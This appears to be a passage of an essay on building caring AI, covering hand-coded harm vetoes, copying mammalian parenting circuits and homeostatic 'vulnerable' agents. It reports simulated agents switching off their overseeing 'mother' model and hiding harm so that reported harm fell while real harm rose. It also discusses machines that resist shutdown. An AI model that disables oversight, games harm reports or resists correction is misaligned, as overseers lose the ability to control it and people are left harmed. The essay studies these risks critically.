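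The score also has to account for later consequences. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, a child that judged only immediate harm would work on its own task, because that harms nobody yet. It would then have too little time to replace the water and serve it.

Balogh gave the child a forward-looking score and trained it with two people, then removed the mother, moved the child to a world with four people and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. In all five runs, harm stayed at the unavoidable level of about 0.012 events per step. In a related test, a child without the score left people unserved at a rate of 0.354 per step.

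None of this copies a biological mechanism. Balogh describes the child's care as "learned in origin and instinct-like only in function". Nothing in the system corresponds to the MPOA, dopamine, or a state that changes how strongly the child responds to need. The closest thing to an instinct is the list of what counts as harm, which the child can't change. It plays a role similar to Byrnes's steering subsystem, but Balogh wrote the list by hand for a world where thirst and poison are already labeled, so the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise.

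The child pursues its own reward and isn't trying to end anyone's thirst, either. It serves people reliably because the veto rules out ignoring their requests, not because it has empathic concern. The lack of concern may not matter to people who need water, but it matters for Hinton's claim that a caring machine would want to keep caring. Balogh hasn't shown that the child would generally keep the veto if it could remove it. In a version where the child could switch off the mother during training, it did so when the reward for serving people was less than about 82% of the reward for its own task.

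In one experiment, Balogh gave the child a way to hide harm. A child that had learned from reports of harm hid it almost constantly, so reported harm fell to zero while real harm rose to 0.264 events per step. A child that judged by what actually happened to people kept real harm near the unavoidable minimum. A machine that learned to care about reports of people's welfare could similarly neglect the people, whether or not its design copied the brain.

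Balogh also tested later learning by training networks on a new task designed to make their internal representations of a harmful word and a harmless one similar. Without protection, two of the three networks ended up forbidding every action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech. Rejecting any learning step that would lose a required judgment prevented both failures. This worked because Balogh could list every judgment that mattered. When he let two people ask for water at once, a situation missing from the original list, the old scores permitted harmful choices. His experiments also made selfish behavior more tempting, but they did not make the child more intelligent than its mother, the situation that worries Hinton.

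### What a copyist could use from biology

Anyone trying to copy the parenting circuit itself would have more evidence to work from now than when Byrnes published his theory, although nearly all of it comes from mice.

| What the design needs | What experiments on mice provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A signal of need | Pups' cries and smells, which activate the MPOA more strongly together | The exact cues that activate it when an adult is distressed |
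| A link to reward | A connection from the MPOA to the VTA that makes mice work harder to reach pups | Evidence that the mouse wants the other's relief and not just contact |
| Control by the animal's state | Hormones and social experience that strengthen care or stop attacks | A state in a machine that could safely do the same job |
| Care for adults as well as young | Neurons active during pup care that mice also need for comforting adults | Evidence that human brains use the same cells for both |
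| Care that survives learning | Experience that makes mice comfort others more or less | How the link holds as an animal's concepts change |

The last row matters most for AI. A mouse's idea of a pup probably changes little during its life, and smell keeps the idea tied to real pups. But a machine that kept learning might come to understand people in terms its designers never anticipated. Byrnes's theory includes a mechanism that would stop ordinary learning from erasing sympathy, but nobody has looked for it in an animal.

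### What comes along with care

A faithful copy of a mother's care would also include her favoritism, such as a ewe's preference for her own lamb. Hinton presumably wants AI to mother all of humanity, but the animals with the strongest attachments are often the most selective. A machine that treated its owner as its child might treat everyone else as competitors for resources.

It might treat some of them as threats, as a nursing rat treats an intruder near her nest. In a system that controlled weapons or computer networks, this response could be the most dangerous thing to copy.

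Care in mammals can also be switched off, as the virgin male mice show. In Byrnes's theory, regarding someone as an enemy reverses compassion, so a machine with the full circuit would have a reason to make its enemies suffer. Such a machine would be worse than an indifferent one, which would have no reason to prolong anyone's pain.

One reply is that a designer can leave these parts out. Byrnes doesn't want to copy every human instinct and would omit spite, bloodlust and status-seeking. In his circuit, a programmer could prevent spite by never letting f fall below zero.

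Some evidence suggests that the parts can be separated, since different pools of MPOA neurons affect grooming, the effort to reach pups, and fighting between males. It is less clear whether a mother's aggression can be separated from her care. A convincing test would have to remove the aggression completely and show that her care did not decline.

A designer may be able to remove a part without being able to predict what the rest will do. Copying the motivation to reach others but leaving out whatever turns it toward care might produce something like the virgin males that climbed a barrier to attack pups. Likewise, Sympathy Reward without Approval Reward might lead to the forced drugging that Byrnes fears. Even preventing spite by never letting f be negative has a side effect. A bully's enjoyment then counts in favor of the bullying, and with enough cheering spectators, the combined enjoyment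 could outweigh the victim's pain.

So the experiments support selecting parts as a research strategy, but they don't yet show that someone could choose the good parts from a list and be confident of the result. It would help to build simple simulated animals with the full circuit, remove one part at a time, and see how their behavior changes after a long period of learning.

### Whether care needs chemistry

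The philosopher Paul Thagard objects to maternal AI more fundamentally, on the grounds that computers lack the chemistry and physiology of parental care. A mother's care depends on hormones such as oxytocin and prolactin, and on the body they act on. If these are part of what caring is, then a program that imitates the circuit's signals still does not care for anyone.

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of. They would answer that simulated caring can be real, just as a simulated calculation gives a real answer. On their view, prolactin matters to a mouse because it makes neurons respond more strongly to pups, and a number in a program could play the same role in a machine.

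The animal experiments give this reply some support, because some of the chemicals and bodily reactions involved were not necessary. Voles without a working oxytocin receptor still looked after their pups, and rats on a heart-steadying drug still freed their companions.

But these animals all had living bodies and other hormones that could take over. Replacing one chemical with another doesn't show that an animal could do without chemistry. Hormones also do more than a single signal in a program would, since they change many circuits at once and alter hunger, sleep and milk production. A functionalist can accept all this and say that a good copy must reproduce those effects too. Copying would then be possible in principle, but much more work than connecting a distress detector to a reward.

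For safety, it may not matter whether the machine really cares, as long as it reliably protects people in situations its designers didn't foresee. Thagard's objection still matters if physiology makes care reliable. Damasio thinks an animal's feelings matter to it because they are about a body it must keep alive. If he is right, a machine that copied only the signals would lack what makes them matter.

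## Building vulnerable machines

The vulnerability route starts by giving a machine something at stake, which Damasio thinks copied signals would not do. Supporters hope that a machine with a body to maintain would care what happens to itself and, with some further help, to people.

### Why anything would matter to a machine

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. Programmers give a chess program the goal of winning, and losing does it no harm. An animal has a stake in what it does, because it dies if its body drifts too far out of balance. In Man and Damasio's view, feelings reflect the condition of the animal's body and guide what it does next. A machine that had to regulate itself in a similar way might acquire something like feelings, and with them a reason to care about what it does.

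According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio think today's robots don't need feelings because people keep them charged, connected and at the right temperature. A robot would need feelings only if it could be harmed and had to protect itself. They suggest building such a robot from soft materials with sensors inside, so that a cut through its skin would threaten the parts underneath and the robot could detect the damage. Deep learning would link events outside the robot to changes inside it. They expect this robot to invent its own ways of staying safe instead of relying on a programmed response to every danger.

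A Roomba vacuum cleaner already drives back to its charging station when its battery runs low. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from a robot that feels bad about having one. It suggests an artificial insula, a hub that would label the robot's internal states as good or bad and connect them with events around it. A low battery would then affect much more of the robot's behavior, but it is less clear why the label would make the robot feel anything.

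*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) tested whether vulnerability helps a machine learn. The researchers built a neural network that classified handwritten digits, and let the digits speed up or slow down the network's learning. They then kept changing which labels went with which data. The vulnerable network adapted better than ordinary ones, especially when the changes came fast. This is a practical reason to build such networks, but it is weak evidence that anything mattered to this one. A learning rate that responds to events could be useful in a changing world even if nothing matters to the network.

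### From its own harm to other people's

The proposal requires a vulnerable machine to become concerned for itself and then for others. Man and Damasio don't claim that the second step follows from the first. Their two rules for robots, quoted in Science News, are "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". They think a robot with feelings would be safe provided that it also knew the feelings of others. They expect good behavior to come from "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others", which designers would have to build.

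An essay on Edge makes the same distinction with sharks and dolphins. It claims that both can feel but only dolphins feel for others, and that this difference probably comes from the circuits that make parents look after their young. Its evidence, that dolphins often protect human swimmers, is not very strong, because swimmers whom dolphins ignored have nothing to report. But the distinction still applies to any animal that protects only itself.

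In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues criticize most work on artificial empathy for neglecting affective empathy. Engineers teach machines to recognize emotions, which is cognitive empathy, and to respond in a suitable tone. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this promotes sociopathic behavior, because a sociopath can also read people and say the right thing without feeling anything for them. They conclude that an AI must be vulnerable and have affective empathy too. Crable adds that human sociopaths at least fear for themselves, whereas an AI has no pain or death to fear.

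The comparison with psychopathy is right about reading emotions. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), which is sympathetic to empathic AI, also warns that a competitor or an enemy can profit from a good model of what others think and feel. But the comparison gives less support to the case for making AI vulnerable. People with psychopathy also have bodies at risk, so an AI that had acquired only self-concern would resemble them more closely than an AI with no interests at all would.

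Damasio has received a US patent for his idea, but Crable's description of it leaves the same gap. Undesired actions would destabilize the variables that represent the machine's health, and good actions would stabilize them. If programmers decide which actions are undesired, the machine's "health" is a reward function, and they still have to work out what to reward.

### Four kinds of agent and a hungry partner

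In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the second step in simulations. The simulations build on Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food shared it through a mesh with one that had none.

Each simulated agent has an energy level and a drive, D, which measures how far that level is from where it should be. The agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, and its reward is the reduction in its drive from one step to the next:

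reward = β × (D now − D next)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. An agent gains reward by eating when it is hungry and loses reward as it gets hungrier. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- With no empathy, the agent's drive depends only on its own energy, and it can't see its partner's.
- With cognitive empathy, it can see its partner's energy, but its drive still depends only on its own.
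- With affective empathy, it can't see its partner's energy, but its partner's drive counts toward its own.
- With full empathy, it can see its partner's energy and its partner's drive counts toward its own.

The last two use homeostatic coupling, which adds another agent's unmet needs to an agent's own. The total is D = D_own + w × D_partner, where w is the weight on the partner's need. Yoshida and Man set w at 0.5.

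The agents lived in three worlds. In the simplest, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a helpless partner. Each agent is either fed or hungry, and the simulation restarts if either stays hungry for ten steps in a row. The second world is a row of five positions, with food at one end and the partner trapped at the other, so the agent has to fetch the food and carry it across. In the third, both agents move freely around a two-dimensional field. An agent whose energy falls too low can't move until its partner feeds it, and a sudden accident can have the same effect on either agent.

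Yoshida and Man ran each condition 20 times in each world. Helping emerged only with coupling. Agents without empathy rarely passed food, and being able to see their partner's hunger made almost no difference. In the simplest world, agents with affective empathy couldn't tell when their partner needed food, so they passed it often and gave more than enough. Agents with full empathy passed food mainly when their partner was hungry. In the two-dimensional world, a coupled agent would collect food and take it to a partner that could no longer move.

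### One choice in the simplest world

Yoshida and Man don't calculate the value of a single choice, but it is easy to work out from their settings. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when it is fed and 3.00 when it is hungry. A fed agent stays fed if it eats, but has a 0.1 chance of being hungry at the next step if it gives its food away.

Suppose the agent is fed and its partner is hungry. Passing the food raises the agent's own drive by 0.1 × 2.95 on average, or about 0.29, and lowers the partner's by about 2.95. The agent therefore gains by passing if w × 2.95 is more than 0.29, that is, if w is greater than 0.1. The table gives the agent's expected drive after each choice, rounded to two decimal places. A lower drive is better.

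| Weight on the partner's need (w) | If it eats | If it passes the food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

With w at 0, the agent should always eat, however hungry its partner is. Knowing the partner's state can't change this, because the knowledge has no effect on the reward. Yoshida and Man reach the same conclusion from a diagram of the possible states. So in the simplest world, the failure of cognitive empathy follows from the rules, and the 20 runs mainly confirm that the learning worked.

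The weight w also determines who eats first. If both agents are hungry, eating relieves the agent by 2.95 and passing the food counts for w × 2.95, so an agent with a w of 0.5 feeds itself before its partner. An agent would need a w above 1 to put its partner first, as Hinton wants AI to do with people.

### Learning what an expression means

In these first experiments, the agent received its partner's exact energy level. Animals have to work this out from faces, cries and posture, so Yoshida and Man added a version in which each agent's energy produces an "expression", a set of five numbers that the other can see. The agent trains a small network, the decoder, to infer its own energy from its own expression. Because both agents' expressions depend on energy in the same way, it can then use the decoder on its partner. The hiker similarly judges how cold her shivering friend is from how cold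 she is when she shivers herself.

The table shows how many steps both agents stayed alive in the world with five positions, with 95% confidence intervals. For comparison, Yoshida and Man also tried an untrained decoder with random settings.

| What the agent had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sight of the partner's decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
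| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and sight of the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that began at its ideal energy and got no food would starve after about 333 steps, so an agent that only observed its partner did little to keep it alive. Coupling increased survival about sixfold. The benefit of adding observation is less certain, because the intervals for coupling alone (2,147 steps) and coupling with observation (2,625 steps) overlap.

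An agent coupled to its partner through an untrained decoder, which gave an essentially random reading of the partner's expression, still kept the partner alive three to five times as long as an agent without coupling. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and leave it unexplained, but they suggest it may be related to energy varying continuously in this world, since it didn't happen in the simplest world, where an agent is only ever fed or hungry. Perhaps even a random network tends to give larger outputs when the partner is further from its ideal energy. The agent could then reduce its drive by feeding its partner, even though its estimate of the partner's hunger was wrong.

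If so, a coupled agent can help for a while using a signal that only roughly tracks need. It would stop helping, or help in the wrong way, whenever the signal stopped matching the need, as happened when Balogh's simulated child learned to hide harm. The trained decoder has a related weakness outside the simulation. It works because both agents express hunger identically, but a robot has nothing like a human face to show its battery level, so a robot that interpreted people by reference to itself would have little information to use.

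### Who put the care in

The agents that helped differed from those that didn't only in coupling, which the designers wrote into the reward. All of the agents could starve, so vulnerability alone did not produce care in these simulations. Yoshida and Man (2024) drew much the same conclusion from the first version of the work, stating in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* that helping seems to need some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

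The vulnerability route is therefore much closer to circuit copying than it first appears. The weight w plays the same role as the friend-or-enemy term in Byrnes's formula. Mice also seem to have a link of this kind, in the path from an observer's shared stress to grooming. That link evolved in mice, but designers would have to build it into a machine.

The agent's own needs may also contribute nothing to its motive for helping. An agent driven only by its partner's hunger would gain by passing food at any weight on that hunger above zero, because its own hunger wouldn't affect its drive. It would soon starve, so a drive to feed itself is useful for keeping an agent alive to help. The agent's own energy also lets it learn to read expressions. But Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent driven only by its partner's hunger, so we don't know how much of the helping depends on the agent being at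 risk itself.

Unlike the women who could walk away from Elaine, a coupled agent can't escape its partner's distress, because the partner's hunger adds fully to the agent's drive wherever the agent goes. The agent can reduce that part of its drive only by feeding the partner. An agent that could also lower its drive by looking away from its partner's expression might learn to do so, because that takes less work than fetching food. Adding this option would be a simple test of whether homeostatic coupling produces anything more than personal distress.

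### Whether dependence could do the same

A defender of the proposal could object that these worlds were too simple. In two of them, the partner had nothing to offer in return. Real animals live for years among others they depend on, and perhaps care for others would develop under those conditions without anyone building it in.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) argues that an agent that can break down beyond repair has to keep its options open, because it can't predict what it will need. The paper describes these options as empowerment, roughly the range of future situations an agent can bring about by its own actions, which falls to zero when the agent dies. Over a long enough period, an agent's options also depend on others, who can share food and information or do things it can't do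 alone, so it protects its own ability to act by protecting theirs.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that there is no sharp line between what belongs to an agent and what doesn't, because the agent is part of the world and controls even its own body imperfectly. It may come to treat a partner that is reliable and coordinates well with it as an extension of itself, and so look after that partner. They call this a "slippery slope" from coordination to care.

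They cite a simulation of an agent and a pet as support. The agent's only aim was to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible, yet it gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move around more. The researchers had included the pet's situation in what the agent represented, so a pet that could move more gave the agent a more varied future by its own measure. That looks like another form of coupling. Variety is also different from welfare, since a pet running about in panic may have as varied a future as one at play.

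The two-dimensional world is a more direct test, because either agent could have an accident and depend on its partner for rescue. Agents without coupling still didn't learn to help, even those that could see their partner's energy.

This counts against the argument, but less than it seems to. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the learning method discounted a reward 500 steps away to less than 1% of its immediate value, so an agent had almost no reason to keep its partner alive for a future rescue. It also lost little reward when its partner died. The simulation restarted, but a well-fed agent without coupling had hardly any reward left to earn, because reward came only from reducing its own drive. A fairer test would make accidents common, give future rewards more weight, and make agents lose more reward when a partner dies. Agents might well learn to rescue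 each other under those conditions.

They would then be helping because it benefited them. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that helping may begin this way, and hope that it deepens as the agent's sense of itself expands. But one use they propose for caring machines is looking after old people. A frail patient can do little to widen a robot's future options, and a patient with dementia is neither reliable nor easy to coordinate with. A machine much more capable than people would need them even less. Dependence may be a good basis for cooperation between equals, but the relationship that worries Hinton is unequal.

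A machine with a stake in its own survival also has a reason to resist being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one might be more willing to accept correction because it shares people's priorities. They also expect an agent to be careful about drastic actions once it has learned that some things can't be undone. That caution would be welcome, but permanent shutdown is also irreversible for the agent, so the same caution could make it harder to correct.

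### What research on pain adds

The placebo painkiller experiments fit the proposal, as does the finding that mice groomed less when researchers damped their stress response. Both suggest that mammals use their own states in responding to others. A machine with no states of its own would have to respond to others some other way.

But the people born without pain and the kidney donors, who were less sensitive to pain than others, count against the idea that more vulnerability means more concern. Together with psychopathy, these cases suggest that engineers wouldn't make a machine more caring just by making it easier to hurt.

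### Machines that suffer

If Man and Damasio are right about feelings, building a vulnerable machine may mean building one that can suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) says he fears a "second explosion of negative phenomenology", a great increase in bad experiences, this time in machines. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) adds that people could make such machines in enormous numbers, with no reliable way to tell whether they were suffering.

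This objection applies especially to the vulnerability route. According to *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023), an engineer who makes a system able to experience things as bad has supplied the critical ingredient of suffering. Man and Damasio want to supply something very similar, because they think things going badly for the machine would give it a reason to act. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses worries that present AI suffers, arguing that feelings need a physical body that maintains itself. Even if that argument is reassuring about chatbots, it gives no reassurance about a machine designed to have such a body.

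One possible answer is that the machine's bad states would only work like bad feelings. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) uses the term "functional valence" for states that do what pleasant and unpleasant feelings do, without necessarily being felt. Yoshida and Man's agents probably have no more than this. In the simplest world, each agent is a very small network and one number for its energy, and few people would worry about switching it off.

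Man and Damasio can't rely on this answer for the machines they hope to build, because their claim that a robot would behave ethically assumes that it is "already capable of genuine feeling". Damasio also says, in an interview for Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, that robots would need some vulnerability to be conscious. A robot with genuine feelings can suffer. Without them it wouldn't suffer, but its good behavior would then depend on the coupling in its reward function, which a programmer could write without giving the robot a body.

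Engineers might try to keep the feelings and remove the suffering. *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020) argues that suffering involves an unpleasant state, a system's model of itself, and the experience of losing control. A machine without that kind of self-model might register damage and respond to it without suffering. But engineers who build vulnerable machines are trying to create something close to a self that can lose control of its own condition. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* also doubts that anything could serve the function of pain without the suffering.

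Christov-Moore and colleagues' answer about shutdown could be extended to this objection. If a powerful machine with no stake in the world is the greater danger, then some risk of suffering in machines might be worth accepting to avoid that danger. This argument gives a reason to take the risk but doesn't show that the risk is small. It also depends on the vulnerable machine being safer, which nobody has shown.

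Homeostatic coupling would make the problem worse. An agent that counts its partner's hunger as half its own is badly off whenever its partner is, even if the agent itself has eaten well. A robot coupled this way to a ward of a hundred patients in pain would take on part of each patient's distress and could not leave.
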